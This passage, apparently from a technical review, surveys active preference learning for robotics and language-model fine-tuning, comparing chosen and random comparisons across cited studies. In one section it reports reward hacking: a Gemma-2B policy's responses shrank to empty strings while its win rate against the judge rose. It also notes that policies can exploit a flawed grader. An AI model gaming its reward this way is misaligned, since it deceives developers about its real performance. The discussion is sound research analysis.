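Das and colleagues' method comes from optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that plans measurements in advance. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest error bar among all predictions. A D-optimal design shrinks the volume of the region in which the weights may lie. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both depend only on how wide the error bars are, not where they lie.

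Suppose the reward difference of one pair is between 2 and 8, and that of another is between −0.5 and 1. The first interval is four times as wide, but the winner is already known because the whole interval is above zero. Zhao and Jun's simpler method therefore scores a pair by

half the width of the interval − the distance of its centre from zero

The first pair scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the second scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the learner asks about the second.

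They calculated how many fewer answers their method needs for d pairs that each depend on a different feature. The two options in each pair differ in reward by 1, except in one pair, where they differ by a small number ε. To find the better option in every pair, a G-optimal method, which spreads its questions evenly, needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while their method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200, ignoring logarithms and constants.

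The number of questions guaranteed to suffice for their more elaborate method depends on the problem and is smaller when most winners are clear. They also proved a lower limit on the number of questions any reliable method needs. Again ignoring logarithms, the main term of their guarantee is within a factor of about 2.8 of this limit if no reward difference exceeds 3, but the factor rises to about 2,800 if differences can reach 10. The proof also requires the learner to ask people all its chosen questions again at the end, because the error bars are valid only for questions chosen without looking at the answers.

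The aim here is to predict the winner of every pair, including near-ties. In the example, the extra 100 answers are used to determine which of two responses is better when they differ by 0.1 points. A learner that only needs a good policy should often skip such a question. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all responses properly, not just find the best one, but they leave open how much this helps the policy trained on it.

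### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption about the reward | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | About d²/Δ² answers | Weighted sum of known features | A smallest gap Δ above zero, known in advance |
| Exploring, then asking | About H·D²/m² answers | Each action is good or bad, with answers from a model class of limited complexity | A margin m for every question, and either finitely many states or transitions that are linear in known features |
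| Choosing the most uncertain context | Worst gap of order 1/√T | Weighted sum of known features | Bounded weights |
| Comparing successive policies | Regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) | One unknown number per action | Finitely many actions and only one context |
| Asking about unsettled winners | Fewer answers when winners are clear | Weighted sum of known features | A fixed pool with no exact ties |

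All five also assume that the learner has the right model of how people answer.

A neural reward model violates the assumption that the features are known, because training changes them while the learner is still choosing questions. Freezing every layer except the last restores the assumption, but then a weighted sum of the frozen features has to match what the person wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B, which makes d² nearly 17 million even before dividing by Δ². A learner may need far fewer answers than this upper limit, but the bound doesn't help in planning how many to collect.

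The bound also becomes very large when the smallest gap Δ is close to zero, as it is for a language model that can usually change a word in its best response and get another almost as good. Das and colleagues extend their analysis beyond weighted sums to other reward classes of limited complexity, but the true reward must still belong to the class.

The examples of failure carry over to larger problems better than the guarantees do, because a method that can get stuck with three actions has no general guarantee on larger problems that contain such a case. But the examples treat the three rewards as unrelated, and a network that generalises from one response to another might not stay stuck, so the examples don't show how often the failure occurs in practice.

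### Choosing who answers

When several people answer, they usually differ in how carefully they compare. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give each person a reliability b, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b·(R(B) − R(A))))

If A is better by 1 point, a person with b = 4 picks it 98% of the time, and a person with b = 1 picks it 73% of the time. The less reliable person can still be the better one to ask, because mistakes help show how large a gap is, as with the crumb and the plate earlier. Suppose we want to know whether A is better by 1 point or by 3. The reliable person would pick it at least 98% of the time in both cases, while the other person would pick it 73% of the time if the gap is 1 point and 95% of the time if it is 3.

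The information gain, in bits, for three equally balanced uncertainties is:

| What the learner doesn't know | b = 4 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A is better or worse by 1 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Whether A is better or worse by 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Whether A is better by 1 or by 3 | 0.009 | 0.072 |

The best question depends on who will answer it. If only the last two questions are available, the learner should ask the reliable person about the close pair and the less reliable person about the size of the gap.

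Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern for bell-shaped beliefs. The most reliable person is the best choice when the learner's belief about the reward difference is wide or centred on zero, but a less reliable one is better when the belief is narrow and clearly to one side of zero. They tested this with 21 simulated people, with reliabilities from 0 to 4, and a restaurant-recommendation reward with three weights. The learner received 100 random comparisons and chose only who would answer each one. It learned the weights more accurately this way than when it always asked the most reliable person, picked people at random or always asked somebody with b = 1. On average it asked reliable people first, to find out which features were good or bad, then less reliable ones, to find out how much each feature mattered.

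Whom to ask can also depend on price. If the learner knows that one of two clips is better by 1 point but not which one, ten independent answers from people with b = 1 together provide 0.78 bits, slightly less than the 0.87 bits from one answer by a person with b = 4. A specialist with b = 4 is therefore worth about ten times the ordinary fee for such a question, but much less for a question about the size of a gap.

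These results depend on people making more mistakes when the options are close. If someone answers one question in ten at random, regardless of how far apart the options are, those errors don't show the size of the gap. The learner also has to know each person's reliability in advance. In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed a method that chooses comparisons by D-optimal design and models the expertise of the people answering.

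Barnett and colleagues also assume that everybody wants the same thing. If one person prefers a quiet robot and another a fast one, the learner will treat their disagreement as error and rate the two sweeps as nearly equal, although neither person thinks they are.

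## Whether chosen questions beat random ones in control and robotics

In 2012, a learner that chose its questions solved a simple control task with about a tenth as many as one that asked at random. Results from later experiments, which used neural reward models and harder tasks, are much less consistent.

In the best-known test, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the answers. To choose questions, they selected the 10% of candidate pairs on which the three models' predicted preferences had the highest variance. They used this rule on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games.

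Christiano and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. In one version, the learner kept all three reward models but asked about random pairs, so only the choice of questions differed. A program gave the answers, 700 per run in robotics and 5,500 per run in Atari. Choosing questions by the models' disagreement beat random choice on some tasks, did worse on others, and made no clear difference on the rest. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation and wrote that a learner should ideally estimate the value of each answer.

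The start of each run may have reduced any benefit from choosing questions. A quarter of the robotics comparisons and 500 of the Atari comparisons showed an untrained policy, when the reward models had few or no answers to learn from. At that stage, the models' disagreement would have come mostly from their random starting weights.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) built on this system in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, but went back to random questions because they had found that using ensemble disagreement to choose questions was no better and slowed updates to the reward model. Demonstrations helped much more. Starting from a few games played by an expert typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

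### Seven possible explanations

In a master's dissertation at Oxford, Clarke tried to explain the mixed results of 2017. Most of the tests used CartPole, in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole from falling over. A program compared the clips, and Clarke counted how many comparisons the learner needed before its policy reached the standard score for solving the task.

| Possible cause of the poor results | Test | Result |
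|---|---|---|
| The reward model keeps training instead of starting afresh after new answers | CartPole, with and without a fresh start | A fresh start helped chosen and random questions alike |
| The learner chooses too many questions at once | CartPole, ten at a time or one at a time | One at a time needed fewer answers |
| The acquisition function is wrong | CartPole, four functions | None was significantly better than random |
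| The method of measuring uncertainty is wrong | CartPole, ensemble or dropout | Neither was significantly better than random |
| The uncertainty estimates are poor | CartPole, with copies added to the pool | Chosen questions avoided the copies |
| The reward is too easy to learn | Small grid with a goal | No gain over random |
| Too few clips are informative | Small grid with a goal and lava | Chosen questions beat random ones |

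The four acquisition functions were information gain, predictive entropy, the standard deviation of the predicted preference, and the variation ratio, which is 1 minus the probability of the more likely answer. Clarke ran each 20 times.

The result about choosing ten questions at once fits the earlier explanation that the highest-scoring questions tend to be near duplicates. But Clarke varied the batch size only for information gain. A learner that asks random questions might also do better if it updated after every answer, so some of the improvement may not come from avoiding duplicates.

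In the test with copies, the learner drew 50 candidate pairs, added 50 copies of one of them, and asked five questions from these 100. With random choice, about half the questions were about the same pair, and the task took more answers to solve. Choosing by information gain worked about as well as before, so the ensemble could be used to detect repeated questions. This is a fairly easy test, because a useful estimate must also rank questions when none are repeats.

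CartPole took only about 30 answers to solve. Clarke suggests that it is solved before the uncertainty estimates become useful, and cites an image-classification study in which chosen labels did no better than random ones until the classifier had about 50 labels.

The next tests used a grid of 16 cells, where reaching the goal earned 1 point. An agent moving at random reached it in 17% of clips, and choosing the questions didn't help. Clarke then added a lava cell that took away 1 point and cut the clips to a single step. Now about 95% of clips scored 0, 4% ended in lava and 1% reached the goal. In about nine in ten random pairs of these clips, both clips score 0. Among 50 candidate pairs, an average of one includes a clip that reaches the goal. Five random questions have only about a 10% chance of including such a clip, but a good selection rule can pick it out of the 50.

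Information gain and the standard deviation both beat random choice on this task, as uncertainty sampling did on Lewis and Gale's rare newswire categories. The variation ratio did significantly worse than the standard deviation, probably because it gives its highest score to every pair of clips with a prediction of 50%, including the many that really are tied.

Clarke concluded that choosing questions should help under three conditions:

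1. Learning the reward takes more than a small number of answers.
2. The agent produces informative behaviour often enough.
3. Some of that behaviour gets into the pool of candidates that the learner scores.

These conditions don't fully explain the 2017 results. The simulated robotics tasks seem to meet all three, since they took hundreds of answers and almost any clip shows a robot moving in a better or worse direction. But choosing the questions still didn't reliably help. Choosing questions may also help only when informative pairs are rare enough for random choice to miss them, as they were in the grid with lava.

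The evidence for the conditions is weak. The gain in the grid with lava comes from three runs, and the result for the grid without lava comes from one. Clarke needed 40 runs to get a reasonably steady average on CartPole. The answers also came from a program that made no mistakes, and both environments are far smaller than a robot's.

### A benchmark with imperfect teachers

Two years later, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, reported a clearer success for chosen questions. It compared several selection rules within PEBBLE, the system that Hu and colleagues later criticised for asking about outdated behaviour. The task was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, and each result was the average of the middle half of ten runs.

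In PEBBLE, choosing questions by ensemble disagreement or predictive entropy beat choosing them at random. Spreading questions as widely as possible over the recorded behaviour did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Combining uncertainty with this kind of coverage was worse than using uncertainty alone. PEBBLE asked 200 questions per session from a budget of 2,000, so large batches don't always cancel the benefit of choosing questions. It begins by exploring without any reward so that its first clips are more varied than those of an untrained policy. This may have given the selection rules better candidates.

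The success of predictive entropy is surprising because it tends to select tied pairs. Lee and colleagues checked this with a simulated teacher that answered "equal" when two clips had nearly the same reward. The two uncertainty rules received more of these answers than the other rules but still produced better policies. A reliable "equal" is informative because it means the clips' total rewards are close. If people had to pick one of two tied clips, their choices would be mostly noise, and predictive entropy might do worse.

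The benchmark's main purpose was to test learners on less than perfect answers. Besides an error-free teacher and the one that reports ties, it has a teacher that follows the Bradley–Terry model, one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one that skips a question if neither clip shows anything good, and one that is short-sighted. The short-sighted teacher gives step t of a clip with H steps the weight

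0.9^(H − t)

In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about two thirds of the total weight, so this teacher would mostly ignore a plate that broke at the beginning.

Both learning systems in the benchmark often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers. However, each teacher has only one fault, and none gets worse during a session. The comparison of selection rules also covers only one robot. Results on other tasks have varied. Information Directed Reward Learning, for example, beat random questions on average over eight control tasks but did worse than them on one.

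### Results from 2026

The largest recent gain comes from a simulation of devices that assist the body, such as exoskeletons. In Park and Collins (2026), *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a learner infers which physical outcomes a user cares about. The effect of a device setting on a particular body isn't known in advance, so the learner trains one model to predict outcomes, such as the energy used in walking, and another to predict the user's reward for them. In each round, which would take about two minutes, the user tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one.

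They compared random questions, information gain about the reward, and a new rule called boundary lookahead. The new rule first collects a set of settings for which the user's preference is still unclear. For each candidate trial, it imagines the possible outcomes and answers, updates both models, and calculates

score = U now − average U after the trial

where U is the average information gain still available from the settings in the set. Boundary lookahead therefore favours a trial that would also settle comparisons the user hasn't made.

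The learners had to predict a simulated user's preferences with an error of at most 10%. On average over 30 users, this took:

| Rule | Answers | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 958 | 32 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

How much chosen questions helped depended on the test. The default simulation had eight outcomes, and as Park and Collins raised the number, information gain lost its advantage and eventually needed more answers than random choice. Its predictions for the easiest pairs were also worse than the random learner's. Park and Collins suggest that with many outcomes, information gain tends to choose questions about regions where the reward models disagree but are only extrapolating. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage in both tests.

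Better predictions didn't always lead to a better device setting. When the learner could choose any setting at the end, boundary lookahead and information gain did about equally well. Boundary lookahead did best when Park and Collins restricted the available settings in 210 different ways, as a hardware change might.

The comparison used simulated users whose preferences came from the same kind of Gaussian process as the learner's reward model. Boundary lookahead had a similar error with three other kinds of simulated user, between 6.4% and 7.7% after 1,000 answers. No real user has tried the system, and even 14 hours of trials would be a lot to ask of one person.

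Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, found a much smaller gain. Their system learns from several teachers with conflicting priorities, such as speed and low energy use, and trains a separate reward model for each. It normally asks random questions. On a running robot, they also tried using predictive entropy to score ten times as many candidates as they needed, then asked about the most uncertain ones. Over five runs, the chosen questions did consistently better than random ones, but by a small margin.

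Adikari and colleagues conclude that how much behaviour a question covers matters more than which clips it shows. With 300 questions per teacher, clips of 50 steps led to better final policies than clips of 35 steps or a single step. But a program reads 50 steps as quickly as one, while a person has to watch them, so longer clips take a person more effort even when the number of questions is the same.

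LEMUR's design may also have limited the benefit of choosing questions. All its questions come from recordings the agent made before it began learning the task, so the selection rule could not pick questions about the trained policies' behavior, including any behavior that exploited the reward models.

### What a program's answers leave out

In every comparison so far in this section, a program answered the questions, and a program that makes no errors can make difficult questions look more valuable than they are.

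Take two questions. The learner is already 95% sure which clip is better in the first, and has no idea in the second. Now suppose that a person gets the first wrong 2% of the time, because the difference is obvious, and the second wrong 35% of the time, because the clips look alike. The information that each answer gives about which clip is better, in bits, is:

| Who answers | Learner is 95% sure | Learner has no idea |
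|---|---|---|
| Error-free program | 0.29 | 1 |
| Person | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The uncertain question is worth more than three times as much as the other one with the program, but less than a third as much with the person. A selection rule that prefers uncertain questions can therefore beat random choice in a simulation but do worse than random choice in practice.

Unlike the program, people can also decline to answer. Christiano and colleagues' contractors could click "can't tell", and the system then discarded the comparison, even though the contractor had already spent time on it. The contractors were told to expect many such cases in the pendulum task, where the cart was often off the screen.

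Unlike people, a program that answers the questions doesn't get tired or take breaks. Progress on one robot was irregular because a contractor didn't keep to the usual schedule. Christiano and colleagues suspected that uneven work also hurt the Atari results by concentrating the answers on a narrow part of the game. In most of the games, people's answers were about as useful as the same number from the program or slightly worse, and often about as useful as 40% fewer answers from the program. Each task had only one run with human answers. All of these runs used questions chosen by disagreement, so they can't show whether choosing helped.

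A program judges clips by a formula, but people may use other criteria. Christiano and colleagues removed the original robotics tasks' penalty for large motor forces because people can't see such forces in a video. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's true return on the screen as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because it looked less clumsy or more direct. Displaying the return probably brought their other answers closer to the program's, so people may disagree with the program more often than this study suggests.

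Sometimes these differences help. In the racing game Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent learned more than a comparable agent trained on the game's own score. But Ibarz and colleagues found that human answers were clearly worse than the program's in three of nine games and better in only one. Their contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The agent then got stuck repeating the behaviour they had rewarded instead of exploring further.

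### Few runs and weak random baselines

Reinforcement learning results vary so much between runs that the worse method can easily score higher in a small experiment. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, and choosing the questions raises the average score by 10. With five runs of each method, random questions will still have the higher average about one time in five. With three runs, as in the Atari tests and Clarke's grid with lava, this happens more than one time in four. Researchers would need 32 runs of each method to make the expected difference twice its standard error.

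Given this uncertainty, when choosing questions by disagreement does worse than random choice on one task out of 15, the result may be due to chance, and so may a better result. Park and Collins could test with 30 simulated users because their learner doesn't have to train a policy by reinforcement learning after each answer.

How well random questions perform also depends on how researchers set up the baseline. In Clarke's experiments, retraining the reward model from scratch after new answers helped random questions as much as chosen ones. Hu and colleagues got better results than PEBBLE partly by asking random questions about recent behaviour only, so choosing randomly from good candidates can work better than choosing selectively from outdated ones. Researchers may underestimate random questions if they tune the clip length, clip source and question timing for the selective learner and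 then just switch off the selection.

The number of reward models also matters. Choosing questions by disagreement requires several models, and averaging them can improve the reward estimate however the questions are chosen. For this or a similar reason, Christiano and colleagues kept all three models when they chose questions at random. Clarke tested random questions both with one model and with an ensemble. In the grid with lava, the ensemble seemed to make random choice worse, so comparing the selective learners only with a random learner that used an ensemble would have made their advantage look larger.

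### Studies with people

Few researchers have compared chosen and random questions using answers from real people, and the results don't favour choosing. Choosing questions did not improve any of Zhou and Biyik's methods when crowd workers answered, and it made little difference with the six people in Shin and colleagues' study. Both studies drew their questions from a prepared collection, so neither tested a learner that asks about its own changing behaviour.

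Most user studies, including those by Bıyık and colleagues and by Merker and colleagues, compare one way of choosing or explaining questions with another, so they can't show how many fewer answers a robot needs when it chooses its questions instead of asking random ones.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes which questions the robot can choose from, not how it scores them. The robot draws several plausible reward functions that differ as much as possible, plans the best trajectory for each, and asks about the pair with the highest information gain. It also redesigns the scene. To learn whether a person minds it driving on grass, for example, a delivery robot can generate a map in which the short route crosses grass and the long one is paved. In a user study, people reported that these questions took less mental effort than those of earlier methods, and they preferred them. The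 method requires that the robot can simulate the new scene and that people judge it as they would a real one.

People also judge the robot by the clips they see. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that choosing clips by information gain can make a robot seem to stop improving just as its estimate of the person's preferences becomes accurate. This method picks clips that look different but have nearly equal predicted rewards, whether high or low. A robot that has almost learned to clean a table may therefore keep showing two different mediocre attempts, and the person may give up on it. The 2012 system by Akrour and colleagues made this less likely because it compared each new trajectory with the best one so far.

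## Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers also use the query loop to fine-tune language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the state, and the whole response is a single action that ends the episode. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt.

A robot has to move to produce a clip, but a language model can write 16 responses to a prompt using only computation. Those 16 responses form 120 pairs, so 200,000 prompts offer 24 million possible comparisons. Labeling a comparison takes a lot of work, since a person may have to read two long answers and check the facts in both. The learner therefore has to choose which prompts to use and which two responses to show for each.

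Training usually also keeps the policy close to a reference policy, the model as it was before RLHF. It maximises

average reward − β · KL(policy, reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the response probabilities of the two policies differ, and β sets the size of the penalty.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive it from the formula for the policy that maximises the objective above:

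π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The best policy starts from the reference probabilities and shifts them towards responses with high rewards. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) is impractical because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other:

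r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β · log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the language model's weights to minimise the usual cross-entropy loss. Researchers call β · log(π / π_ref) the implicit reward of a response. When β = 0.1 and A's implicit reward is 1 point higher than B's, training has raised the odds of A over B by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If A is 200 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), making each token about 5% more likely produces an increase of about this size.

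Before DPO training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. The policy therefore gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, even if one is nonsense, and every answer updates it with a weight of 0.5. The policy still learns from a pair with a nonsense response, while a reward model that already scores nonsense low would learn almost nothing from it.

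DPO trains only one policy, so it has no ensemble whose disagreement could guide the choice of comparisons. Han, Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing all the comparisons before any are labelled, which also suits companies that send out labelling work in large batches. They proved upper and lower bounds on how far the final policy falls short of the best one. In both bounds, the choice of comparisons matters only through a single matrix, which measures how well the comparisons determine the parameters that affect the policy's value. Choosing comparisons to improve this matrix beat common selection heuristics on two standard datasets.

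### A tenfold saving in labels

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, fine-tuned a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Their method works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. Each of 100 reward models predicts the preferred response in all 120 pairs.
3. The learner asks about the pair on which these predictions have the highest variance.
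4. After 64 comparisons, each about a different prompt, the learner updates the reward models and the policy.

A hundred separate models of this size would be impractical. The ensemble members instead share one large network and differ only in small networks on top of it, including the fixed random ones that Osband and colleagues proposed. Together, the small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

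One of their prompts asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the learner would learn from a preference which reading is right.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. But offline training differs from it in several ways, as a comparison of their four algorithms shows:

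| Algorithm | Where the responses come from | How it picks the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial policy | At random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | At random |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | At random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | Highest variance among 16 responses |

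The tenfold figure compares the last row with the first, but only comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of choosing pairs. (The information-directed version also has a larger output network, but that change didn't help the other algorithms.) Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and choosing pairs each bring large gains. They plot the win rates of both online versions but don't state how many labels choosing pairs saves by itself. Online learning with random pairs already did much better than offline training, so choosing pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving.

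Some of the online gain also depends on a small change to the training rule. The usual rule makes a response more likely if its predicted chance of winning is above one half and less likely if it is below. With this rule, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive number to every training signal prevented the collapse.

Their abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

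win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

to the results, where n is the number of labels, and used it to predict that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline. That extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they used. Such predictions are very sensitive to b. Halving the share of comparisons that the policy loses takes 2^(1/b) times as many labels, which is 1,024 times if b is 0.1 but only 323 times if b is 0.12.

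The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It made random errors according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it was more realistic than an error-free program. However, the same simulator determined the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit a flaw in it would have had a higher win rate. Asghari and colleagues also say they don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

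### No consistent gain over random pairs

Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, where the current policy keeps producing new responses. Their selection rule first picks the prompts whose responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Three reward models of varying quality and models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family provided the labels.

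They also checked something that Asghari and colleagues don't report, which is whether the models kept their general abilities. They measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On the task of learning to give harmless answers, selection had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations of judge and model, and random choice had the higher one in the other six. A few combinations show how different the results were:

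| Model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Change in accuracy, random | Change in accuracy, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |

Random choice did badly on both measures in the first three rows. Oh and colleagues attribute this to occasional runs in which the model collapses, and suggest that selection may make training fragile models more stable. They describe this mainly as a problem with Gemma-2B, but in their results Llama lost almost as much accuracy with the DeBERTa judge.

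Each average covers three runs, and in each of the three rows, one collapsed run would be enough to explain both the average and the spread for random choice. In that case, three of the nine random-choice runs would have collapsed, and none of the nine runs with selection. If three of the 18 runs were going to collapse regardless of method, all three would be random-choice runs about one time in ten, so this is at best suggestive evidence that selection prevents collapse.

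A model could reach a high win rate through reward hacking. In one clear case, with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the responses got shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, while the win rate rose above 70%. Someone who looked only at the win rate would have counted the experiment as a success.

Selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, about 20 times the 9 seconds that random choice took. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify. That is reasonable with AI judges, because their labels are cheap. If people had to read a whole batch of responses, three more minutes of computing would hardly matter, but selection would still have to save them some work.

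### How far the two results conflict

The tenfold saving at Google DeepMind and the lack of gain in Oh and colleagues' experiments were measured against different baselines. Random choice in Oh and colleagues' study already used fresh responses from the current policy, so it corresponds to Asghari and colleagues' online algorithm, not their offline one. Part of the tenfold saving was therefore available to both sides of Oh and colleagues' comparison.

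The selection rules also measure different things. Response entropy is high when the policy gives many different responses to a prompt, even if it is sure which of them is better. A request for a poem about the sea will produce varied responses however much the learner knows about the person's taste. A large difference in implicit reward even means that the policy is confident about which response the person will prefer. If the difference is 3 points, the policy predicts the preferred response with 95% confidence, so the person's answer has a weight of only 0.05 in the update unless the prediction is wrong.

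In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the entropy-and-margin rule, which did well with a Gemma model but worse than random choice with Llama-2. Their explanation is that early in training, the policy is often confidently wrong, so pairs with large margins expose its mistakes. Later, its confident predictions are mostly right, so it learns little from the pairs the rule picks.

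Their own rule estimates uncertainty from the policy's gradients. The gradient of a response's implicit reward shows how each weight in the network would have to change to raise that reward. For a pair of responses, the score is

g = gradient for A − gradient for B

score = √(gᵀ · V⁻¹ · g)

where V adds up g · gᵀ over the pairs already chosen. This is the same kind of score as in the threshold rule for asking, with gradients in place of fixed features. It is high when learning from a pair would change the network in a direction that earlier pairs didn't cover. Lin and colleagues compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers to make this practical. They also scale all gradients to the same length, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones.

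In each round, the learner chose 50 pairs of responses from 3,000, formed by pairing the three responses to each of 1,000 prompts. It picked the prompt and the pair together. It earned higher rewards than random choice and two other selection rules on summarising Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions, though the differences sometimes disappeared by the last round. As in the Google DeepMind study, the reward model that supplied the labels also graded the results.

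So selection can beat random choice even with DPO, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result applies most directly to the one rule they tested. They suspect the cause is more general, and that pretrained models need little steering and already produce informative pairs. That may contribute, but it can't fully explain the result, since Asghari and colleagues reported a gain from selection with a larger model than any Oh and colleagues used.

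### Pairs with a clear winner

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty about the reward isn't always best either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of responses for the same set of prompts. Thirty language models each wrote a response to every prompt, an ensemble estimated the rewards with error bars, and an AI judge scored the responses in the chosen pair.

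Suppose the estimates for three responses are A = 4 ± 0.5, B = 3.5 ± 2 and C = 0 ± 0.5. The range of plausible preferences is

A over B: 12% to 95%

A over C: 95% to 99%

B over C: 73% to 99.8%

InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range, A and B. The researchers also propose two new rules. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper end, B and C, because that pair may have a very clear winner. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws two reward functions from the ensemble and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other.

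For each rule, Melikidze and colleagues used the labelled pairs to train a policy by DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain over the untrained model on benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy trained by DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two likely best responses) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
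| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Best and worst according to the judge | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing comparisons with InfoMax produced a worse policy than choosing them at random, but not a worse reward model. This may be because, at the start of DPO training, every answer from the judge pulls the policy with a strength of 0.5, even if it pulls in the wrong direction. If the judge prefers the better response 95% of the time, the average pull towards it is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the judge prefers it only 55% of the time, the average pull is 0.05, so it takes nine such labels to match the average pull of one clear label. A reward model that already predicts the clear result learns less from it.

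This also helps explain why ensemble disagreement worked for Asghari and colleagues. They used their labels to train the reward model, which then supplied the signal for training the policy. For the policy training, they added pairs of the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. In DPO, the same labelled pair has to serve both purposes.

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim of matching results with one-sixth of the data. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs. Policies trained on random pairs did much better when Melikidze and colleagues used IPO or SimPO instead of DPO, but only with large datasets.

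The last row of the table weakens the case for active learning. Its method always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. This rule uses no labels or uncertainty estimates, yet it gave the best DPO policy. Most of its advantage came from one benchmark, it produced by far the worst reward model, and it did poorly with IPO and SimPO. Still, a clear difference in quality between the paired responses seems to explain most of the gain for DPO, whether or not active learning is used to find it.

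### Choosing the prompts

Asghari and colleagues asked one question about every prompt and left the choice of prompts to future work. Some prompts are poor candidates whichever pair of responses the learner picks. If a user asks "Are you an AI assistant?", nearly all the responses will be "yes" in slightly different words.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each prompt by the variance of a reward model's predicted preferences over all pairs of responses to it. If all the responses are equally good, every prediction is 50% and the variance is 0. If half of them are excellent and half are terrible, many predictions are close to 0% or 100% and the variance is high, up to a maximum of 0.25. Unlike ensemble disagreement, which compares many reward models on one pair, this score applies one reward model to many pairs,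 so it finds prompts whose responses clearly differ in quality rather than prompts on which the learner is unsure.

They proved that for DPO

size of the gradient ≤ C · (preference variance)^(1/3)

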